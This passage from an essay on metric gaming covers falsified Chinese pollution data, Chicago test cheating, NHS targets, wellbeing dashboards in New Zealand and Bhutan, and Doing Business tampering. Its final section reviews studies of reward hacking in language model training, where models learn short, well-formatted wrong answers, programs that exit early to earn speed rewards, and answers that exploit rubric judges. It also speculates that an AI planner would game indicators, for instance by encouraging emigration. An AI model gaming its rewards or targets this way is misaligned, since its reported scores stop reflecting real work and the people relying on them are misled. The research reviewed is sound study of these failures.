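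Stricter rules in one place can also move pollution somewhere worse. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, by Chen, Kahn and colleagues, found that uneven regulation along the Yangtze pushed industry upstream, where its waste does more damage as it flows downstream.

### Altered readings

All of this assumes that the readings are honest, and many from China's cities were not. The government used to count "blue-sky days", on which air pollution stayed below a set level. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *'Effortless Perfection'*, examined daily data from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half of the cities had reported dubious figures near the cut-off for PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across. The suspicious reports tended to come on days when they would be hardest to notice.

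A later reform let researchers estimate the size of the distortion. City environmental bureaus had been collecting readings and passing them on without outside checks. From late 2012, the central government had the stations send it their data directly, in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) collected the exact date of the switch for 654 stations in 123 cities. After the switch, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the new average. The PM10 monitors had not changed, and a satellite measure of airborne particles showed no jump.

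The distortion was widespread but far from universal. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that PM10 rose after the switch to automated monitoring in more than 70% of the cities with separate estimates, and that the rise was statistically significant in 33. Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air were more likely to have understated their pollution. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch. Some of the increase came from greater publicity about pollution, but people had probably been protecting themselves too little while the figures looked good.

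Readings for other pollutants changed much less. Nitrogen dioxide rose by 6%, and sulphur dioxide didn't change significantly. China's air pollution index was based on whichever pollutant was worst, which was PM10 more than 90% of the time, so officials would have gained very little by understating the others. Scoring by the worst indicator is supposed to direct effort to the most serious problem, and here it seems to have directed the falsification there too.

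Automation reduced misreporting of air pollution, but it didn't make city air significantly cleaner. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used satellite data covering the whole country from 2008 to 2017 in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*. After the switch, air within three kilometres of a monitor became 3.2% cleaner than air in unmonitored areas, but the effect on cities as a whole was too small to distinguish from zero. Satellites also detected less industrial activity near the monitors. The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly described special measures around monitors, such as restrictions on traffic and coal.

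The gap was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before. When officials could no longer change the data, some of them cleaned the air around the monitors. This is better than falsifying the data because people who live near monitors do breathe cleaner air, but those people tend to be richer and more urban than everyone else.

The problem continued after outside firms took over the monitoring stations in 2016. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) show in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that reported pollution kept falling, while satellite measures dropped at first and then stayed flat.

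Growth figures had the same weakness. The economist Yongwei Nian compared Chinese counties' reported growth with satellite measurements of the growth in their lights at night. After a 2009 reform that relied on survey teams in some counties, overstatement in those counties fell by 0.58 percentage points relative to other counties, or about 5% of average reported growth.

Satellite readings work well as a second measure of pollution because a mayor can't have the high ones left out. Five more pollution statistics from the same city bureau would have added much less.

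### Two tests in Chicago

Chicago had a second measure of what its pupils knew. In 1996 its public schools began holding back pupils who did badly on a reading and mathematics test, and putting schools with very low reading scores on probation. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob compared the results with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern districts. Scores rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for a school reform.

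The state of Illinois ran its own test, which had no such consequences for pupils or schools. Younger pupils did no better on it than before. If they had improved at mathematics in general, their scores should have risen on both tests. Jacob went through the high-stakes test question by question and concluded that the gains came mostly from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder on the day.

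Schools also placed more pupils in special education and moved effort away from science and social studies, much as Holmström and Milgrom would have expected. Rewarding both mathematics and reading kept schools from abandoning one for the other, but it didn't protect unrewarded subjects such as history.

Some staff cheated. Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt looked for classrooms with suspicious answer patterns and implausible jumps in scores that vanished the next year. They estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

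The Illinois test was a useful check partly because Chicago didn't reward results on it. If the city had noticed the discrepancy and started to reward both tests, teachers would have had a reason to drill for both. Pupils might well have learned more, because two tests cover more of mathematics than one, but Chicago would have needed a third, unrewarded test to find out whether they had.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

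The evidence from England is more favourable to targets. Around 2000 the government tried to cut long waits in the National Health Service (NHS). It published star ratings for hospitals based on a few key targets, mostly about waiting, and a larger set of other indicators. Managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood accept that reported waiting times improved dramatically but doubt that the figures can be taken at face value. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some services' recorded times bunched suspiciously just below that limit. National auditors had earlier found that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

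In their most disturbing case, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatient appointments without falsifying records, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's own incident reports, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. This closely matches what the theorems describe, because new and follow-up patients needed the same doctors, so neglecting the unmeasured group freed time for the measured one.

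Carol Propper and colleagues looked for this kind of harm across the whole system in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010). They compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same target regime, and added data on individual English hospitals. The targets shortened waits, and they found no clear evidence that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored care. They suggest that targets may work when nearly everyone agrees that something needs to improve, as patients, doctors and politicians did about waits.

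Both accounts could easily be true. The NHS treats millions of people a year, so 25 patients losing their sight would not noticeably change a national average. Hospitals also did not report follow-up delays in a form that Propper and her colleagues could compare across the country. Their study is good evidence that the targets did not cause large, general harm to the kinds of care they could observe, and that matters more than the Bristol case when deciding whether to keep the targets. The Bristol case is more useful for judging what an optimizer that pursued the targets harder would do, because staff at an eye clinic found the trade on their own.

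### What a stronger planner would change

The people in these studies had limited ability to search for ways to raise their scores. A mayor could close a factory, put pressure on a polluter or have a reported figure changed. A teacher could drill pupils, skip history or change their answers afterwards. Neither could compare a million combinations of such actions and pick the one that raised the score most. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the worst outcomes that the same targets would permit.

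Most of the people involved also seem not to have gamed their targets. Jacob and Levitt's minimum estimate of cheating suggests that well over 90% of Chicago classrooms may have had no serious cheating in a given year, although altering a few answer sheets is easy. Many Chinese cities showed no significant jump in reported pollution when monitoring was automated. Some of this restraint came from fear of getting caught, but surely not all of it. Most teachers think cheating is wrong, and a doctor who sees patients going blind may report it. An AI planner that maximizes a score has no such reluctance unless somebody builds it in, so the share of people who gamed their targets is a poor guide to how often the planner would.

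These studies could only find harm to things that somebody had recorded, such as mercury in rivers, science teaching or the sight of patients in Bristol. If the same targets made Chinese officials less honest with each other or Chicago's children less curious, researchers could not see it in these datasets. Among the attributes left out of the targets, the recorded ones are probably also better protected than average, since someone cares enough to pay for the data. A finding of "no harm elsewhere" in a field study therefore means that researchers detected no harm to the most visible of these attributes.

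None of the studies randomly assigned some officials to a short list of indicators and others to a long one. J-PAL's *Designing Performance Indicators for Career Incentives* describes a planned experiment that would come much closer. Some Chinese civil servants would be judged by a published score based on a few precise indicators, and others by a larger but noisier set. A third group would be judged by a fixed set of indicators whose weights their superiors could choose. These groups would be compared with the existing system, which leaves evaluation entirely to superiors' discretion. The results would help show whether using more indicators is worth the extra noise, at least for human civil servants.

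For now, the most useful practice to copy is probably tracking measures that nobody is rewarded for improving. Satellites, night lights and the Illinois test exposed false progress because nobody's career depended on them. Officials in the river basin could likewise keep some indicators out of the planner's objective and measure them only after work begins. They would also have to avoid screening proposals with those indicators, because the search would then start to favour plans that looked good on them too.

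## Case reports: New Zealand, Bhutan and the World Bank's business ranking

New Zealand's wellbeing dashboard, Bhutan's policy screening and the World Bank's index of business regulation all used many indicators, but people tried much harder to raise some than others, which limits what each scheme can show about gaming. New Zealand's ministers did not risk their jobs when they adopted the dashboard, whereas Chinese officials who missed a river pollution target could lose theirs. A Bhutanese ministry whose draft policy scored badly might have to rewrite it. The World Bank's index had no legal force, but heads of government promised to improve their countries' rankings.

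### New Zealand's wellbeing budget

The New Zealand Treasury set up its Living Standards Framework in 2011 to base its economic advice on more than GDP. *Beyond the Bottom Line*, an opinion piece by Gail Duncan in Waatea News, says the framework drew its indicators partly from the OECD and partly from local concerns. It also tracked four kinds of capital, much as the OECD does.

In 2019 Jacinda Ardern's government used the framework to choose the priorities of what it called the Wellbeing Budget: mental health, child wellbeing, the aspirations of Māori and Pacific people, productivity, and a shift to a low-emissions economy. Ministries had to explain how their bids for new money would improve wellbeing. But no formula merged the indicators into a score, so ministers used the framework as a guide and could overrule it.

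The best-known item was a mental health package of NZ$1.9 billion. The New Zealand Government's *BUDGET 2019* promised a new frontline service that would help 325,000 people with mild to moderate needs by 2023/24. According to DPMC, the prime minister's department, 57% of the money went to health, 24% to housing, 9% to an inquiry into historical abuse and the resulting claims, and 7% to prisons.

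Reviewers reached different verdicts on the package, depending on what they looked at. In 2021 the ministers Robertson and Little welcomed a government review that found most initiatives on track, with more than 200 general practices seeing over 11,000 people a month. The following year, the Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission found no significant fall in waiting times for specialist care and no change in specialist services in five years, according to 1News' *Mental health advocate not much improvement despite 19b* (2022). In 2024 the Auditor-General found that many young people's needs were going unmet, that their waits for specialists were getting longer, and that agencies didn't know enough about the nature and scale of those needs (RNZ, 2024). The Commission calculated in its *MHA Budget investment report* (2024) that agencies had spent or committed 92% of the money by June 2023.

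These findings are compatible, because the new service was for people with mild to moderate problems and long waits for specialists don't show that it failed. But an official who tracked only spending, or only the number of people seen, would have thought that mental health care was going well. New Zealanders learned otherwise because independent bodies examined what the package's own progress figures left out.

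### The 2020 law and its repeal

In 2020 Parliament wrote the approach into the Public Finance Act. The finance minister had to state wellbeing objectives before each budget, explain how they would support long-term wellbeing, and later explain how they had guided the budget's decisions. The Treasury had to publish a report on the country's wellbeing every four years.

The law set no targets and attached no penalty to a worsening indicator. Objectives had to relate to social, economic, environmental and cultural wellbeing, or to anything else the government thought would support wellbeing in the long term. A minister could therefore comply without changing any decisions. In 2024 a new government with little sympathy for the idea met the requirement by declaring that its existing policy goals "are also the Government's wellbeing objectives".

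The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) recommended repeal. It argued that the objectives added a second set of priorities that readers could hardly distinguish from the first, and that nobody could be sure the law had achieved its purpose. It cited an assessment in the *Public Sector Journal* in which Derek Gill found that wellbeing budgeting had made no appreciable difference to major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes.

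The Treasury also considered a stronger law that would have defined wellbeing more tightly and required governments to set objectives as outcomes they would later have to answer for. It rated this option above the existing law but below repeal, reasonably predicting that future governments would find it restrictive and might well amend or abolish it. As a result, New Zealand never tried the version that would have pressured ministers to raise the numbers.

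The decision had little evidence behind it. The New Zealand Treasury's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), a disclosure statement, lists no published review or evaluation that informed the policy. A Treasury panel found that consultation on the proposals fell short of the required standard because officials had asked only other public bodies. Most respondents to a 2018 consultation had supported a legal duty to state wellbeing objectives.

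Nicola Willis, the finance minister, was blunter than her officials. In the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), she said that a strong economy and better public services already advance wellbeing, and that the Treasury should focus on economic and fiscal advice instead of "hazy feel-good ideas that sound nice, but don't deliver better outcomes".

Opponents made two different arguments. WEAll Aotearoa's *Public Finance Act Submission*, from a group campaigning for an economy built around wellbeing, warned that budgets would narrow to short-term measures such as GDP and net debt, and that governments would then spend too little on preventing illness and protecting nature. DPA's *NZ Parliament Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), from a disabled people's organisation, focused more on the risk of losing data. Wellbeing reporting covered disabled people's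 housing, health, experience of discrimination and trust in others. The government was also planning to end the five-yearly census and its disability survey.

DPA's argument seems stronger, because a country that stops recording how disabled people live will find it much harder to notice when a policy hurts them. If the objectives barely affected budgets, removing them should barely affect budgets either. That also counts against Duncan's suggestion that record homelessness resulted from dropping wellbeing, unless she means the government's spending choices more than its reporting duties.

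New Zealand's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* received assent on 2 April and came into force on 1 July. It removed the words "and wellbeing" from the heading of the relevant part of the law and repealed the requirement for a wellbeing report. Governments must still state long-term objectives for at least five variables: spending, revenue, the balance between them, debt and net worth. New Zealand therefore still has a compulsory dashboard, but it covers only the government's finances.

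The UN's expert group cited New Zealand as a success in its May 2026 report, even though Parliament had already passed the repeal. A general election in November hasn't changed the position so far. The final count on 27 November left neither side with a majority (Xinhua, *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock*, 2026). On 1 December, the governing parties were still negotiating with the centrist Opportunity Party (Chapman, *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*, 2026).

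### How Bhutan screened draft policies

Bhutan came closer than New Zealand to approving plans by their effect on indicators. Its index of Gross National Happiness measures how people live now, so the government needed another way to judge proposed policies. The Centre for Bhutan Studies developed a screening tool in 2008, and the Gross National Happiness Commission, the country's planning agency, ran it. The commission's *Protocol for Policy Formulation* sets out the procedure, which covered every public policy except royal commands and urgent national needs.

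1. A ministry sent the commission's staff a concept note of a few pages by the end of October. The cabinet decided by the end of January whether the ministry could go ahead.
2. The ministry drafted the policy. It had to consider the alternatives, consult the people affected and check for conflicts with existing laws. The commission's staff commented, and the ministry revised the draft.
3. The two sides met to discuss how the happiness criteria applied to this particular policy.
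4. The ministry and the commission each held a screening. At least 15 people took part, including gender and environment representatives and outsiders with a stake in the policy. They received the draft a few days ahead and scored it individually.
5. Scorers gave reasons for their marks. Wherever they expected harm or didn't know what would happen, they had to suggest a measure to reduce the risk.
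6. The ministry presented the draft to the commission, and the commission's staff presented the scores. The commission could endorse the draft, ask for changes or appoint a task force to study it further.
7. The cabinet took the final decision. If it made major revisions, it could order another screening.
8. The commission evaluated the policy after adoption and used the findings to refine it.

Scorers marked each criterion from 1 to 4. For stress, a 1 meant the policy would make more people stressed, a 2 that the scorer didn't know, a 3 that it would make no real difference and a 4 that it would reduce stress. The original version had 23 criteria, and a policy passed if its average total reached the neutral score of 69 (3 × 23). A later version, which the Gross National Happiness Commission described in slides, had 26 criteria and a neutral score of 78 out of 104.

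### What the pass mark allowed

Compared with a neutral score of 3, harm to a criterion lowers the total by two points and an improvement raises it by one, so two improvements offset one harm. A policy that harms eight of the 26 criteria, improves seventeen and leaves one unchanged scores 79 and passes.

The scale also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A policy that abolishes free speech and one that slightly weakens it both get a 1 for rights, and each loses two points.

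*GNH Screening Tool* (Penjore 2008), the original guide, also seems to contain a stricter rule, under which officials must reject a policy with a score of 1 and review one with a score of 2. If the rule applies to each criterion separately, it is a veto and contradicts the pass mark given a page later, which lets good scores compensate for bad ones.

In practice, the Gross National Happiness Commission appears to have gone by the total score. It passed a renewable energy policy that had scored 86.46 from the ministry's panel and 83.40 from its own, although both panels had marked the policy below neutral on equity, corruption, equality before the courts, gender equality and stress. The ministry's panel had marked it below neutral on seven of the 26 criteria. The policy would have failed under a veto. That might have been a bad outcome, since renewable energy is good for Bhutan and the low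 marks gave officials a list of things to fix.

The ministry scored its own policy three points higher than the commission did. Using two panels provides useful redundancy, and here they agreed on the main weaknesses. But all fifteen people read the same ministry's draft, so they will share any errors it contains.

The tool's best feature is how it scores ignorance. A scorer who doesn't know what a policy will do must give it a 2, which is below the pass mark. If every scorer answered "do not know" to every question, the policy would score 52 out of 104 and fail by a wide margin.

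In the river basin, this rule would stop most plans that nobody understands, because officials who can't follow several hundred thousand linked decisions would have to mark nearly every criterion with a 2. The rule protects people only if officials score what they themselves know, and they would be tempted to copy the AI system's forecasts and turn each 2 into a 4.

### Did the scores change decisions?

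According to a popular story about the tool, officials voted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), then scored the proposal against the happiness criteria and voted heavily against it. If this happened, it would be impressive evidence that a list of criteria can make people notice what they had overlooked.

Ideas about happiness clearly influenced Bhutan's decision not to join the WTO, but it's much less clear that a score did. Penjore's guide contains a table in which WTO membership scores 61.75 and fails, but the guide describes the figures as hypothetical, and two of the marks, a 5 and a 6, are above the scale's maximum of 4. The Bhutanese's *Govt says no to WTO for now* reports that the cabinet later decided against joining, although a committee of officials from two ministries had recommended it. The prime minister said a major reason was that people saw the WTO as "anti-GNH".

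The decision didn't last either. BBS's *Bhutan resumes WTO accession negotiations after more than 18 years* reports that the country has restarted negotiations, and Global Issues' *Bhutan’s WTO Path* (2026) described the restarted talks in June. The Diplomat's *Bhutan's Long Journey Into the World Trade Organization* (2024) interpreted the government's renewed interest as a sign that it might compromise on Gross National Happiness.

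There is better evidence that the tool caused ministries some trouble. In an interview with Batra, in *Bhutan*, the commission's secretary, Karma Tshiteem, was responding to reports that a draft mineral policy had failed its screening and that officials thought the criteria too subjective when he conceded that there could be some subjectivity. A tool that never rejected anything wouldn't have drawn this complaint. However, *GNH Policy Screening Tool* (2024), an interview-based study of the country's 2016 economic policy, lists window dressing among the problems it examines.

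Bhutan dissolved the commission in 2022 as part of a wider overhaul of the bureaucracy, and moved its planning work to the finance ministry and the cabinet's office. The overhaul was unpopular, and leaders of the party then in power gave it as one possible reason for losing the next election, according to BTI's *Country Report 2026* (2026).

### Rising scores and departing citizens

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index rose in each survey from 2010 to 2022, but The Diplomat described high youth unemployment, an entrenched income gap and worrying rates of emigration. People's decisions to leave are evidence about their lives in Bhutan, which the index cannot record because its interviewers only speak to residents.

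Emigration can even raise the score. In the example village of ten, the index was 0.667. If the worst-off villager moves away, it rises to 0.716, although nobody who stayed is better off. If the villager with enough in all nine domains leaves instead, it falls to 0.630. The effect therefore depends on who leaves. Young Bhutanese with the education and savings to work abroad probably aren't the country's worst off, so emigration is unlikely to explain the rise in the official figures.

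Helping unhappy people to emigrate would still be an obvious method for a planner, because it would improve nearly every average on a national dashboard, including those for income and health. Officials can block this by continuing to measure the wellbeing of everyone who lived in the country when the plan began, wherever they live now.

### The World Bank's business ranking

The World Bank began publishing *Doing Business* in 2003. By the end it covered 190 economies and ten areas of regulation:

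- starting a business
- construction permits
- electricity connections
- registering property
- getting credit
- protecting minority investors
- paying taxes
- trading across borders
- enforcing contracts
- resolving insolvency

Local lawyers, accountants and officials described what an imaginary standard company would face in their country's main business city. The World Bank scored each of ten areas from 0 to 100, averaged the scores with equal weights and ranked the countries.

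The index was powerful because it ranked countries. Verdict reports that leaders as different as David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin based national targets on it, and that the World Bank made some loans conditional on improvement. India rose from 142nd to 63rd between the 2015 and 2020 editions.

Much of that reform was probably real and useful, since a needless six-week wait to register a company helps nobody. But in India the Bank measured only Mumbai and Delhi, so a government that wanted a better rank had a strong incentive to fix procedures there before helping shopkeepers in cities like Patna, much as Chinese officials cleaned the water just upstream of a monitor.

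The ten areas were broad only from a company's point of view. The index measured the burden of regulation on businesses and gave very little credit for what regulation protected. *A Landmark Victory*, by the Oakland Institute, a campaigning research group, accuses the ranking of starting a race to the bottom in which governments dismantled labour rights and environmental safeguards to attract investors. The charge is hard to test because governments weaken labour laws for many reasons, but it matches what the formula rewarded. An early version gave better marks to countries where firms could easily dismiss workers, until the Bank dropped that component from the ranking after protests. The remaining ten areas left out workers' safety and clean air, so adding more indicators of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

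### Altered data

In June 2020 people inside the World Bank reported irregularities in the *Doing Business* data. That August the Bank announced in its *Doing Business data irregularities statement* (2020) that it was pausing the report and starting an audit, and in December it published corrections. The board then hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), examined improper changes to the figures for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

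China's case is the clearest. The Bank was trying to persuade its member governments to give it more capital, and China was unhappy with its rank. Extracts from press reports at niepelt.ch give the sequence. A few days before publication China stood at 85th, and staff tried to raise its rank by including data from Hong Kong. When that failed, according to the investigators, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, became directly involved. Staff then changed China's figures for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes, and the published rank was 78th. Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund by the time of the investigation, said she disagreed fundamentally with its findings about her role, and the Fund's board kept her on.

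Having ten areas didn't make this kind of tampering harder. Raising the overall score by one point takes a ten-point change in a single area, which somebody might notice, or about three points in each of three areas, where each change looks like an ordinary judgment about how to read a tax rule. The same team compiled all ten areas, so anyone who could pressure that team could influence the entire index. Bhutan's single interview and the Chinese bureaus that collected their own air readings had the same weakness.

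On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) discontinued its Doing Business report, saying that trust in its research was vital. The Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) attributes the decision to insiders who, under pressure from national governments, had pushed the researchers to change their findings, which the researchers did.

The Bank launched a successor, Business Ready, in 2024, starting with 50 economies. It reports separate scores for the rules on paper, the public services that help firms to follow them, and how well things work in practice, with no overall rank. It asks thousands of companies about their own experience as well as consulting experts, so a reform that exists only on paper should show up as a gap between the companies' answers and the experts'. It also gives credit for rules that protect workers, consumers and the environment.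 It's too early to know how well this works, partly because presidents have so far shown less interest in a scheme that doesn't rank countries overall.

### Pressure and its results

| Scheme | What depended on the indicators | How hard people pursued them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's wellbeing budget | A duty to write down objectives and report on wellbeing | Weakly | Little effect on major budget decisions; repealed in 2026 |
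| Bhutan's policy screening | A draft policy's route to the cabinet | Moderately, inside ministries | Some low scores and objections; commission dissolved in 2022 |
| *Doing Business* | National prestige, political promises and some loans | Strongly, by many governments | Reforms aimed at rank; altered data; ended in 2021 |

Nobody seems to have falsified New Zealand's wellbeing indicators, but ministers had no need to, because they could satisfy the law by relabelling existing goals. The dashboard's design therefore shouldn't get the credit. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Bhutan, where a ministry with a weak draft could add some mitigating measures and try again. Both countries' records are good evidence that people can publish many indicators without causing harm, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen if someone badly wanted those indicators to rise.

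Three cases can't establish that pressure made the difference. *Doing Business* also had a single headline rank, which the other two schemes didn't use to judge policies, and its publisher depended on money from the governments it ranked. Either could explain much of what went wrong. The investigation covered only four countries out of 190 in two editions, so most of the data may have been free of tampering. People also look harder for tampering where the stakes are high. If an official in Thimphu had quietly improved a few survey answers, it might never have been reported or investigated.

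More worryingly for the river basin, a scheme could move quickly from the top row of the table to the bottom. New Zealand's indicators were safe from gaming largely because ministers didn't care enough about them. An AI planner whose only goal was to maximize those indicators would have reason to game them even if no voter or investor had heard of them.

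## Experiments on AI systems trained on several reward signals

Language model researchers combine several scores into one number and train a model to raise it over hundreds or thousands of rounds. No government has done this with a dashboard. The researchers can also keep a more accurate evaluator out of the training and use it to check whether higher scores reflect better work.

### How training on a reward model works

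In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Researchers then train a reward model to predict these choices, so that it can score any answer. They use the scores in one of two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *best-of-n sampling*, which is closer to how the river basin's planner works, the language model stays the same. It writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score.

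*Overoptimization* happens when training a system to score higher makes its answers worse. Researchers detect it by having a second, better judge, not used in training, score the same answers. If the training score keeps rising while the second judge's score falls, the system is learning to raise the first judge's score while getting worse at the task.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for a single reward model. Human ratings are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They measured how far optimization had moved the answers from the original model's with a statistical distance, K, which for best-of-n sampling equals ln n −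 (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of K, the gold score followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. If the best result came from choosing among 20 answers, for example, choosing among about 10,000 would be no better than taking one at random. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with searches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

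Simple noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, as in the earlier example of a million plans, the gold score would keep rising. The proxy must therefore have had errors that a search could exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in training methods that use people's preferences directly, without a reward model.

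### Several reward models for the same thing

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of redundancy by training five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. In some runs, they mislabelled a quarter of the response pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. They tried averaging the five scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores disagreed.

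With searches of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented any decline in the gold score. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and 75% higher when they were noisy. Plain averaging still led to a decline with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times as large, which greatly reduced performance. Adding a fifth reward model to an ensemble of four improved results only slightly.

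Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They compared groups of reward models that had the same initial training on general text with groups that had separate initial training. On a summarization task, they chose the top-scoring summary from a set and checked how often a larger reward model preferred it to the original model's summary. The rate was 85.3% with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their initial training and 90% with five trained separately.

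The five reward models still shared some errors despite separate initial training. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data used a list format, but about half of the system's answers did after training on an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. Systems trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Every reward model gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so averaging the scores did nothing to discourage them.

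Ensembles therefore reduced the failure but did not remove the part caused by errors the reward models shared, much as the formula for averaging correlated measures predicts. Training made the reward models' rankings of answers less alike overall, even as the system found habits they all rewarded. Officials who saw their measures of violence disagree more often might take that as proof that the measures were independent, and miss a plan that exploits errors common to all of them.

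### Different measures with a cap on each

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, combined two measures of a chatbot's reply. One compared the reply's wording with that of a reply written by a person, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text-quality scores as a better measure of quality. When they trained the chatbot on either of the first two measures alone, quality by this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point*.

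They then trained the system to raise each measure only as far as its proxy point, using weights that adjusted during training to keep it there. This improved the final quality. A proxy point works like the sufficiency thresholds in Bhutan's index, except that it marks where a measure stops being informative rather than where a person has enough.

The two measures were correlated, so their turning points moved when the researchers considered them together. Caps found by testing each measure separately would therefore be wrong for the pair. Finding the right caps also required repeatedly consulting the better judge, and using more than one measure helped here only because someone could tell when to stop.

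### Easy rewards crowd out hard ones

Newer experiments often combine a reward for correct answers with rewards for other qualities, such as brevity. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a model solving mathematics problems received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had started writing short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Its average scores out of 100 on three sets of test problems are below.

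| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Weights that adapt | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The version that was worst at mathematics ranks first by the mean of the three scores. The list of measures was complete and each was accurate, so adding indicators would not have helped. The adaptive method, which gives more weight to whichever reward is lagging, unstable or no longer improving, prevented the loss here. It isn't always needed, since a weaker model nearly doubled its accuracy under fixed weights, from 8.5 to 15.9, although it reached 18.6 with adaptive ones.

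*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. Suppose a model can aim either for correct answers or for short ones. If it aims for correctness, 91% of its answers are correct and 10% are short, so the average reward is 1.01. If it aims for brevity, all its answers are short and 10% are correct, so the average is 1.10. Training then settles on brevity, even if the model starts out mostly aiming for correctness. If people give correctness nine times the weight of brevity, this shift reduces the average value to them from 0.83 to 0.19.

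Li and colleagues prove this for an idealized form of training and for any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives some credit for achieving only one. The last condition excludes rules such as multiplying the rewards. In this example, multiplying them would give both strategies 0.10, so training would favor neither brevity nor correctness.

One training method gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, while still rewarding correct answers that are long. In one experiment, the share of problems solved within four attempts was 58% under this rule and 22% under a simple sum of the correctness and brevity rewards. Answers were also 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone. Other models trained on simple sums learned shortcuts, such as writing programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed.

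Giving brevity a lower weight only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. This is probably because the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by brevity, and rescaling amplifies that difference to the same size however small brevity's weight is.

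*MO-GRPO* (2025) had tried to fix a related problem. When training on several rewards, the algorithm tended to ignore those that varied little between answers, so a translation system produced more readable text but neglected consistency with the original. Rescaling each reward to the same variance reduced the problem, but Li and colleagues found that the rescaled version collapsed like the others when the extra reward was easy to earn. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes more generally that each component added to a reward may give the system something new to exploit.

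### Checklists with dozens of criteria

The closest laboratory equivalent of a wellbeing dashboard is a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined rubrics with an average of 26 criteria per question, close to the UN group's 31 indicators.

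To separate the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric, the researchers had three stronger AI models mark the same answers against the same criteria. When a weak judge supplied the reward in medicine, all three models rejected 39% of the criteria that the system had newly gained credit for early in training, and 65% later on. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Better measurement therefore greatly reduced these errors.

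Training with the strong judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model's for 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

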